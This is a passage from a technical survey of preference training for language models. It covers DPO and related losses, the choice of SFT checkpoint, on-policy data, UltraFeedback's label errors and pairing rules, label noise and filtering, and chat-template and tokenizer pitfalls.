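| Responses | Those in UltraFeedback, mostly from other models | Five samples per prompt from the starting checkpoint |
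| Choice of the pair | UltraFeedback's own ratings | Best and worst according to PairRM, a small model that compares answers |

Meng and colleagues credit the higher Instruct scores to both the stronger checkpoints and the better pairs, but their design cannot separate the two effects. They also could not tell whether the released chat models had been trained with SFT alone or with a full RLHF process.

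The choice of set-up can reverse the ranking of two methods. With Mistral 7B on Arena-Hard, ORPO scored 3.4 points below DPO in the Base set-up and 4.5 points above it in the Instruct set-up.

### One-stage and two-stage training

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B whether ORPO and ASFT work better in their original one-stage form, which starts from a base model, or after a separate SFT stage. They used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training so that the two-stage runs would not benefit from extra data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT checkpoint itself scored 6.7%.

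| Start | Loss in the preference stage | ORPO | ASFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT and preference terms (one stage) | 14.8 | 14.5 | – |
| SFT checkpoint | SFT and preference terms | 13.4 | 11.4 | – |
| SFT checkpoint | Preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 23.4 |

ORPO gained 9.3 points from the change to two stages and matched DPO on this benchmark, although DPO stayed ahead on Arena-Hard (17.5% against 15.3%). Adding an SFT stage did not help by itself, as the middle row shows. ORPO improved only when Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed the SFT term from the second stage. They argue that the term is redundant there because ORPO's preference term already raises the probability of the chosen response.

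The size of the gain is uncertain because a wider search could have improved either result. The best one-stage ORPO run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a $\lambda$ of 1.0, the highest values in the search, while the best two-stage run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the lowest tried from an SFT checkpoint. The two rates differ by a factor of twenty, so a learning rate copied from a one-stage recipe is unlikely to suit a two-stage run.

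Meng and colleagues also started ORPO from their SFT checkpoints, and found that this worked better than starting from the base models. But the ORPO loss they report includes the SFT term, and keeping that term when starting from an SFT checkpoint did worst in the later test, so their scores may understate how well ORPO can perform. Researchers who compare a one-stage method with DPO should run the method both in its original form and with its preference term alone, starting the second run from the same SFT checkpoint as DPO.

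### How much supervised fine-tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained seven SFT checkpoints on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations) and ran each preference method from every checkpoint. With 5 to 10% of the data (roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations), the models reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2.

With less data than that, the ranking of the methods depended on the amount of SFT. DPO and IPO did best with 1 to 5% of the data, and ASFT, the weakest method with all the data, overtook ORPO and SimPO at 3%. Every run used the best hyperparameters for the full-data checkpoint, so retuning might improve the results for checkpoints with little SFT.

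A checkpoint's score before preference training can be a poor predictor of its score afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.3% after SFT on UltraChat and 6.7% after SFT on UltraFeedback. After training with ORPO's preference term, with beta set to 1, the two models scored about 24.8% and 24.1%.

The checkpoint with the most SFT can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than an earlier one. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on the mathematics of wireless signals, and starting reinforcement learning from the final SFT checkpoint led to noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one. The suggested reason is that long SFT narrows the range of answers a model gives and leaves it less to explore. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes similar results, in which checkpoints with higher SFT accuracy were weaker after identical reinforcement learning.

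The best amount of SFT may depend on whether the next stage trains on fixed pairs or uses reinforcement learning. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code. More epochs of SFT consistently helped DPO and ORPO, but too many limited the gains from reinforcement learning. Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning from one shared SFT checkpoint can therefore favour either method, so a comparison should include at least an early and a late checkpoint for both.

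On some tasks, starting from an SFT checkpoint makes little difference. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT alone, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with both, from one run each. The results are close mostly because the task has only two possible labels. The SFT loss then equals $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model and equals $-\log\sigma(\beta d)$, which is the same loss with $d$ scaled by $\beta$. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks with open-ended answers.

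### Responses the model would never produce

On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained. Researchers using DPO often sample once from the starting checkpoint, as Meng and colleagues did for Instruct, so the data becomes slightly less on-policy with each update. UltraFeedback's original responses are off-policy for nearly any model. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the responses in the data and those the model gives.

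The source of the responses matters in DPO. Suppose a model assigns its own 300-token answers a log-probability of about −150, and assigns −600 to each of two 300-token responses written by other models. Training on those two responses as a preference pair raises the chosen one to −580 and lowers the rejected one to −620. The margin is now 40 nats, so at a beta of 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.018 and the pair has almost no further influence. But the model is still about $e^{430}$ times less likely to write the chosen response than one of its own answers. The loss has no term for those answers, so their probabilities change only because all responses depend on the same weights.

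*P²-DPO* (2026) attributes the problem to a gradient that vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability. This cannot be true at the start of training, because the trained and reference models are then identical and every pair has the same weight. The gradient shrinks later, once the margin has grown, as in the example.

If the model often gives the rejected response, lowering that response's probability changes the model's behaviour directly. But other responses then gain the probability it loses, including responses that are not in the data. Suppose a model has only three possible answers, with probabilities of 5% for the chosen one, 90% for the rejected one and 5% for a third that nobody rated. If an update multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by $e$ and divides those of the rejected one by $e$, relative to the third, the probabilities become 26%,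 64% and 10%, so the third answer becomes almost twice as likely.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in which the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers and zero to a third. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. A model can minimize the DPO loss by giving the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two rated answers' probabilities. When they trained a small network with DPO, the probability of one unrated answer rose from 0.11 to 0.23.

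*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) states a theorem that seems to contradict this. It says that a DPO step does not change the probability of a good response that is absent from the data. The theorem is right that DPO has no direct signal for such a response, but it cannot hold exactly in a real network, where the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses and those probabilities must sum to one.

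Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argued that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. They tested this with artificial rewards for response length. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely gave, but made little difference when the reward favoured answers of average length. They ran these tests with reinforcement learning and related methods, so the results are only indirect evidence that the argument holds for DPO.

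### What happens when researchers regenerate the pairs

Xu and colleagues tested how distribution shift affects DPO, using a dataset about safe and helpful answers. Starting from Llama 2 7B after SFT on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Running SFT on the safe responses in the preference data before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Replacing the dataset's pairs with new ones sampled from that SFT model raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, though helpfulness fell. A learned reward model replaced the original labeller for the new pairs, so the improvement cannot be attributed to fresher responses alone.

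*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that confound by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts, labelling every pair with PairRM, and changing only the source of the responses. Its Llama model is the one in Meng and colleagues' Instruct set-up, and its Zephyr model is a Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, as in their Base set-up. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

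| Starting model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback's responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama did better with its own responses and Zephyr with those from UltraFeedback, so each of SimPO's set-ups had used the source that worked better for its starting model. After one round on UltraFeedback's responses, however, Zephyr gained more from its own. A second round on its own new responses added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on the same UltraFeedback data.

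Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses from other sources, and a stronger one benefits from better responses that are close to its own output. They also propose a test that takes little compute and can be run before training. PairRM compares the model's own responses with the off-policy ones, and whichever source wins more often should be the better training data. The model's own responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The printed formula for this score swaps the two counts.) With DPO, the test picked the better source for eight of the nine checkpoints they tried across these three models.

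The test measures quality, so it is unclear whether on-policy data helps because the model wrote it or because it is good. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on Llama's responses, which added 8.6 points in the second round. Zephyr's own responses had added 9.5 points more than UltraFeedback's, and switching from UltraFeedback's responses to Llama's accounted for 5.6 of those points. Zephyr's own responses still added 4.0 points more than Llama's, but the raw win rates were almost equal, at 37.0% with Llama's responses and 36.9% with Zephyr's.

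*CroCo* (2026) concludes more firmly that the gain comes from the source of the responses rather than their quality. DPO on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, far less than DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses. But the other model was much smaller, so its responses may also have been worse, and quality could explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues' control is the better evidence that quality matters too.

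Pan and colleagues found that adding on-policy data helped more when the chosen responses were good. They started from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and made 10% of the data on-policy by sampling rejected responses from the model. This added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 with good chosen responses and 1.9 with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

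Changing the checkpoint also changes which pairs the reference model ranks correctly. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability is 30 nats higher under the reference model, and training has reduced the gap to 10. The trained model still ranks the pair wrongly, but the DPO margin is already +20. At a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, whereas a loss without a reference model would give it $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73.

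Yuan and colleagues measured how often three Llama 3 8B references were pessimistic on UltraFeedback pairs. Stronger references were pessimistic less often, but even a model trained with SimPO was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs. The measurement used summed log-probabilities, which are usually lower for longer responses, so some of these cases probably reflect length rather than a real preference for the worse answer.

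The proposed remedy, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on pessimistic pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. Its reported average relative improvement over DPO is 41.2%. Relative improvements look large when scores are low. For example, SimPO's 6.4-point lead in the Mistral Base setting is a relative improvement of 42%.

The reference model can differ from the starting checkpoint. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a reference model that has already gone through preference training, and reports better AlpacaEval 2 scores when that model was trained on the same preference data. A paper should therefore name the reference model separately, and a new method that uses a better reference model needs a DPO baseline with the same reference model.

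### Separating the loss from the data

A test of the loss alone should start every method from the same checkpoint and train it on the same preference pairs, which fixes the prompts, the responses and the labeller. Researchers who want on-policy pairs should sample the responses once from the starting checkpoint, before training any method. Published pairs are on-policy only for the exact model that generated the responses, so a set sampled from Llama 3 Instruct is off-policy for Llama 3.1.

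If the new method uses different preference pairs from the baseline, the comparison has to include all four combinations of loss and data. In the table below, the DPO scores are Sun and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the scores for the new loss are invented.

| | UltraFeedback's responses | Regenerated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| New loss (invented) | 28.7 | 35.0 |

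A paper that compared the new loss on regenerated responses with DPO on the original ones would report a gain of 7.3 points, of which 6.3 come from the data and 1.0 from the loss. Each combination of loss and data needs its own search over learning rate and beta, since the best values may change with the preference pairs. If the loss helps on only one of the two sets of responses, the paper should limit its claim to that kind of data.

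A method that samples new responses during training should be compared with iterative DPO, a stronger baseline that generates new pairs from the current model between rounds. The baseline should use the same prompts, labeller, number of samples and refresh schedule as the new method.

It also helps to run plain SFT on the chosen responses, because DPO can come close to doing just that. At the start of training, the gradient for one pair is

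$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

If the rejected response comes from the current model, its term in the DPO gradient averages to zero, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. This leaves $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient on the chosen response. Pan and colleagues proved a version of this for small $\beta$ and tested it on UltraFeedback. Continued SFT on the best responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7% to 35.8%, and DPO with freshly sampled rejected responses raised it to 37.6%. Without the SFT run for comparison, the whole 24.9-point gain would have looked like an effect of preference training.

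## Choosing and cleaning the preference dataset

Many of the comparisons so far used UltraFeedback, but two papers that name it may have trained on different pairs. UltraFeedback's creators released scores for four responses to each prompt, while DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, which must be picked using those scores. Hugging Face, the data-labelling company Argilla and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) have all published versions with the pairs already picked.

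### UltraFeedback's two kinds of score

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and sampled one response from each. GPT-4 then saw all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it saw one response at a time, wrote a critique and gave a single overall score.

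While preparing data for a chat model called Notus, Argilla's staff sorted the responses by overall score and found that some with the top score of 10 had highly negative critiques. A parser that reads "1.0" as "10" would produce this pattern. In the model's documentation, dvilasuero reported about 2,000 problem cases. Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts.

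The error accounts for little of that change. A false 10 affects only its own prompt, so 2,000 of them can change at most about 3% of the chosen responses. The rest must come from ties and from prompts on which the two kinds of score rank the responses differently. Notus later beat Zephyr 7B, which had trained on Hugging Face's version, but Notus's data both used a different scoring rule and excluded the faulty scores. dvilasuero left open which kind of score works better once the error is fixed.

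Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the aspect ratings, together with other datasets, predicted human choices 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for one trained on the overall scores. They suggest the difference arose because GPT-4 applies a more consistent standard when it sees all four responses at once, though faulty overall scores could also have contributed.

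### How each version picks a pair

Argilla describes its versions in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a list of datasets with short notes.

| Version | Chosen response | Rejected response | TruthfulQA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Highest overall score | One of the other three, at random | Included |
| AI2, cleaned | As in Hugging Face's version | As in Hugging Face's version | Removed |
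| Argilla | Highest average rating | One of the others, at random | Included |
| Argilla, cleaned | Highest average rating | One of the others, at random | Removed |
| Argilla, all rejected responses | Highest average rating | Each of the others, in separate pairs | Removed |

The last column matters because TruthfulQA is also a benchmark, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Cui and colleagues included all of its questions among their prompts, so a model trained on an uncleaned version has been trained on the benchmark's questions. People who use the model may not know this. In *TruthfulQA contamination* (YodelJudo), a user had to ask the developers of one released model whether they had filtered these prompts out.

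The reliable way to check for overlap is to search the training prompts for the benchmark's questions. A large gain on TruthfulQA does not by itself reveal overlap. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint on five preference datasets. UltraFeedback raised its TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points, while a code-only dataset raised it by 9.3.

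The following invented scores for one prompt show how the pairing rules differ. Response D is poor and should have an overall score of 1, but the error has raised it to 10.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
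| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |

Hugging Face's rule picks D, the worst response on every aspect. With D's score corrected to 1, the same rule picks A, while Argilla's rule picks B. Both rules draw the rejected response at random, so one version may contain "A over B" and the other "B over A". Models in two papers could then be trained on the same two responses with opposite labels.

Because the rejected response is drawn at random, two researchers who use the same rule with different seeds will draw the same one for only a third of the prompts. Drawing at random also produces pairs that are closer in score than taking the best and worst responses, as Meng and colleagues did for their instruction-tuned models. In the example, B beats a randomly drawn response by 1.5 points on average and the worst one by 3.0.

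Averaging the ratings is also a value judgement, because it gives every aspect the same weight. Someone who cared only about helpfulness would choose A over B. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) makes the related point that when helpfulness and safety conflict, any single label has to favour one of them. None of UltraFeedback's four aspects measures safety directly.

### How often the labels are wrong

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs that crowd workers labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and these workers. If the researchers were always right, about 37% of the workers' labels would be wrong. If instead both groups make independent errors at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, and 63% agreement implies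 an error rate of about 25%.

Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their scores. On about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the rejected response, even though the models had trained on those labels. The researchers then used GPT-4 to relabel the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the average score most strongly favoured the chosen response, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where it most strongly favoured the rejected one. Where the two responses scored almost the same, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance.

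AI labels have similar problems. On 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other sources, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three judges 68.6% of the time. The judges agreed with each other on 55 to 58% of pairs. These rates look low partly because the judges could declare a tie, so random answers would agree only a third of the time.

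Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels of whole datasets with a reward model called FsfairX. It scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three other datasets. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so its agreement with those labels may be too high. A disagreement doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because many of these pairs are nearly tied.

### What wrong labels cost

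In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added label errors on purpose to measure how much they hurt performance. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs sampled from a 770-million-parameter T5 model, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the trained model with the starting model. They tested both summarization and dialogue, repeating each experiment with 5 to 10 seeds.

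Another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

The DPO gradient helps explain this curve. At the start of training, all pairs have equal weight, and flipping a pair's labels reverses its gradient. Randomly flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs therefore multiplies the average gradient by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Raising the noise from 0 to 10% cuts the average gradient by a fifth, while raising it from 30 to 40% halves it.

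Later in training, DPO gives mislabelled pairs extra weight. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the true order of every pair, with a margin of 20 nats. At a beta of 0.1, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, and a mislabelled one has a weight of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. The mislabelled pairs then account for about 65% of the total weight. Long training on noisy pairs can therefore undo earlier progress.

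Gao and colleagues found that raising beta, which keeps the model closer to the reference, generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, another common form of regularization, clearly made the results worse.

### Filtering the pairs

Djuhera and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, dropping every pair in which a reward model prefers the rejected response. The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks after DPO, which used the same training settings for every dataset.

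| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: all pairs | Filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B: all pairs | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO mix (a dataset named after the method) | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

Filtering helped in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although it left fewer pairs to train on. This consistency is more convincing than any single gain, which can come mostly from a few benchmarks. More than half of Llama's gain from filtering UltraFeedback, for example, came from HumanEval (a coding test) and TruthfulQA.

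The choice of dataset made a larger difference. On Llama, the best unfiltered set scored 3.8 points higher than the worst. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the smaller sets, because TuluDPO has about 273,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 about 10,700 prompts, so one pass over TuluDPO gives roughly 25 times as many updates. The best learning rate and beta also change with the dataset.

Cleaning the labels is not enough if the mix of prompts is poor. When Djuhera and colleagues pooled all five datasets and filtered only by label order, Llama scored 51.7, below its score with unfiltered TuluDPO. It scored 56.0 with their full recipe, UltraMix, which also selects prompts by quality and type. But they adjusted the mixture twice after seeing where earlier versions fell short on the same benchmarks, so some of that gain may not carry over to new tests. Researchers who tune a dataset this way should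 count each version as part of the tuning budget.

Gao and colleagues tried a different filter, which keeps only pairs whose two responses have clearly different reward scores. It improved the results when errors were concentrated in pairs with close scores, even though the best threshold removed more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because it used only the size of the score gap and ignored whether the label matched the higher score. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, an advantage that real filters lack.

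On real data, selecting pairs with large reward gaps can hurt performance. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pairs with the largest gaps in HelpSteer3, a human-labelled set, the average score fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Dropping the pairs whose responses were labelled in the wrong order raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Checking the order of the labels is therefore the safer first step.

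### Noise-robust losses

Some methods change the loss to tolerate wrong labels. Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues used for reward models, assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\alpha$. Applied to DPO, with $m$ for the margin, it gives

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest at $\beta m = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the best margin is about 22 nats. This target is the same for correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs, so smoothing may improve a model by discouraging larger margins, even if the labels are clean.

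It is unclear whether such losses keep their advantage once the data are clean. Gao and colleagues used only the ordinary DPO loss. Wang and colleagues come closest to an answer, although they studied reward models. They used their ten models to find suspect pairs, then either flipped or smoothed the labels. Both approaches gave more stable reward models than training on the original labels, so finding the bad pairs may matter more than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues also tried traditional noise-robust methods but considered them a poor fit, because these usually assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

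A paper that proposes a noise-robust loss needs to test both the new loss and DPO on both the original and the filtered preference pairs. If DPO on the filtered pairs does as well as the new loss on the original pairs, the new loss saves a cleaning step but does not produce a better model. Results on randomly flipped labels alone are weak evidence, because real labeling errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality.

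The validation data need cleaning too. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward models trained without any correction scored best on the original validation set, apparently because they had learned errors found in both the training and validation sets. Their scores were less stable on the labels from GPT-4.

### Ties, duplicates, truncation and length

Djuhera and colleagues note that GPT-4 often gave UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses the same score. If two responses tie for first place, code that takes the first maximum picks the one that appears first in the file, so reordering the file can change the label. Models also learn little from such pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on pairs with almost no difference in strength, its accuracy was about 50%. Dropping exact ties is a sensible default.

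Duplicates often enter when researchers combine datasets. TuluDPO already contains much of UltraFeedback, so adding UltraFeedback to it duplicates many prompts. Argilla's version of UltraFeedback with all rejected responses repeats each prompt in up to three pairs by design. Researchers should split such data into training and validation sets by prompt, because splitting by pair would put the same chosen response in both.

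Truncation can remove the part of a response that determined its label. UltraFeedback's prompts average 185 tokens and its responses 305, so a combined limit of 512 tokens will truncate many examples. If the limit falls before two responses diverge, the margin stays at zero and the pair has no effect. If only the chosen response loses its ending, the model learns to prefer an unfinished answer. Dropping overlong pairs avoids both problems but removes the longest answers, so papers should report how many pairs they drop.

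When chosen and rejected responses differ in length, DPO can increase the margin between them without learning anything about quality. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 increases the margin by 2 nats. A difference in length can also reflect some other difference in style. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the accepted programs contain explanatory comments, while the rejected ones contain bugs and no such comments, so a model can separate them by the presence of comments.

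### What to check and record

A researcher can run these checks on the final pairs before any training.

| Check | What to measure | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Read 50 pairs with the highest scores and 50 with the largest gaps | A critique contradicts its score |
| Label order | How often a reward model that has not seen the data prefers the chosen response | Agreement is below about 70% |
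| Ties | Share of pairs with equal scores | There are any, unless the pairing rule covers them |
| Duplicates | Prompts that occur twice, or also occur in the validation set or a benchmark | There are any |
| Truncation | Share of chosen and of rejected responses that exceed the limit or stop mid-sentence | The two shares differ |
| Length | Share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer | It is far from 50% |

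The paper should then give the dataset's full name and revision, every filter, the pairing rule with its seed and treatment of ties, and the number of pairs left. The revision matters because maintainers can correct a dataset without changing its name. An invented record might read: "Argilla cleaned, revision 3f2a91c; no ties; no pairs over 1,024 tokens; response with the highest average score paired with a random other response, seed 7; 52,418 pairs; SHA-256 9be1…". The last item is a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one label or swapping two rows produces a different hash, so other researchers can use it to confirm they have the same file.

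A hash stored with each trained model also helps trace mistakes. In Djuhera and colleagues' results for six additional models, the scores for UltraFeedback and the ORPO mix are swapped between the summary table and the detailed tables. For SmolLM 3 3B, UltraFeedback raises the average by 2.9 points in the summary table but lowers it by 0.9 in the detailed results.

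## Formatting the text: chat templates, special tokens and tokenization

Two researchers can confirm with a hash that their preference pairs are identical as text and still train on different inputs. A language model reads a list of integers, and the same text can become different integers depending on the chat template, the tokenizer and their versions. Mistakes at this step rarely stop a run. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) describes a wrong format as a silent error, because the code raises no exception and the model performs worse.

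### One conversation as text and as tokens

A chat template is a small program, stored with the tokenizer, that turns a list of messages into one string. The tokenizer splits the string into tokens and replaces each with its ID. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints the IDs for a conversation in which a user asks Qwen 2.5 "What's 2+2?" and the model answers "4." The table describes the special tokens in words.

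| Part of the string | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| Turn-opening marker, the word "system", newline | 151644, 8948, 198 |
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | 16 tokens, from 2610 ("You") to 13 (the full stop) |
| End-of-turn marker, newline | 151645, 198 |
| Turn-opening marker, the word "user", newline | 151644, 872, 198 |
| "What's 2+2?" | 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30 |
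| End-of-turn marker, newline | 151645, 198 |
| Turn-opening marker, the word "assistant", newline | 151644, 77091, 198 |
| "4." | 19, 13 |
| End-of-turn marker, newline | 151645, 198 |

Only nine of the 40 tokens come from the two messages. The template added a system message because the conversation had none. When the model answers, the template renders everything up to and including the assistant's opening (the generation prompt), and the model produces tokens 19, 13 and 151645, the last of which is the end-of-turn marker. The template adds the final newline. In preference training, the end-of-turn marker is part of the response, so DPO would sum the log-probabilities of all three tokens.

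Other models use different markers. Llama 3 puts the role name between two header tokens and starts the whole sequence with a BOS token, which Qwen doesn't use.

### A doubled or missing BOS token

Llama 3's chat template writes a BOS token into the string, and its tokenizer adds another by default, so code that applies the template and then tokenizes the result can produce two. The code that irvingjr posted in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* does this because it tokenizes the text with `add_special_tokens` enabled. According to irvingjr, the SFT trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, also enabled this setting. Disabling it for text that has already gone through the template removes the duplicate.

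The duplicate can also appear only at evaluation. Meng and colleagues warn that a later version of the Llama 3 tokenizer, used with the inference program vLLM, occasionally adds a second BOS token, which can change the scores of their released models. They ask anyone who runs AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard with their templates to keep the older tokenizer. Researchers who use the newer tokenizer to evaluate one of these models as a baseline may therefore not reproduce its published score.

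Daniel Han of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, goes further in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), saying that training with two BOS tokens and then running the model with one will ruin the fine-tuning. Neither Han nor Meng and colleagues give scores with and without the extra token. The closest measurement, from *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), suggests the effect is small. Peng, Li and colleagues measured how well base models predict short passages of web text, in nats per token (lower is better).

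| Model | One BOS token | Two | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.32 |

Leaving out the BOS token did more harm than doubling it. But Mistral 7B predicted slightly better without the token (2.39, against 2.44 with it), and Qwen models work well although their developers never used one. The passages had at most 64 tokens, and the first token probably matters less in a long conversation. But a fine-tuned model may be more sensitive to a missing or doubled token than a base model, because it has seen its prompts arranged in only one way.

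The right number of BOS tokens is the number used in training, even if that is zero. In Hugging Face's *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, a user asks why a Llama 3 model from the RLHFlow project has no BOS token in its template. The developers reply that they trained the model without one and therefore removed it from the template. Adding it back would create a mismatch with training.

Printing the first few token IDs of a training example and of a prompt as the evaluation server receives it takes a minute and shows whether the two match.

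### End-of-turn tokens and padding

All sequences in a batch must have the same length, so training code fills the shorter ones with a padding token and excludes padding from the loss. If the padding token is also the EOS token, code that masks every padding ID also masks the real end of each answer. The model then gets no training signal to stop, and after fine-tuning it may write until it reaches the token limit. Han points out that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, came with one token for both roles. The problem is likely to be worst in SFT from a base model, since an instruction-tuned model has already been trained to end a turn.

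Its successor Phi-4 had a related problem. Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) found that the tokenizer used one end-of-text token as BOS, EOS and padding, although chat answers should end with the end-of-turn marker. Unsloth made the end-of-turn marker the EOS token and chose an unused token for padding. In Hugging Face's *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, Microsoft's staff agreed that fine-tuning had used the end-of-turn marker, but noted that pretraining had also used the end-of-text token. They merged the changes after running further tests.

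The fix caused a new problem. A later proposal on Microsoft's model page reports that Phi-4 ends many short answers with the end-of-text token, which no longer stops generation. After "The capital of France is Paris." the model gives that token a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn marker 0.27. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, therefore always chooses the end-of-text token here and continues with unrelated text. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 does not help much, because the two probabilities become about 0.80 and 0.20. The proposed remedy is to stop on either token.

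A judge will mark down a correct answer that is followed by unrelated text. The error may affect two methods unequally, because preference training changes the probabilities of both ending tokens, and one trained model may give a higher probability than the other to the token that stops generation.

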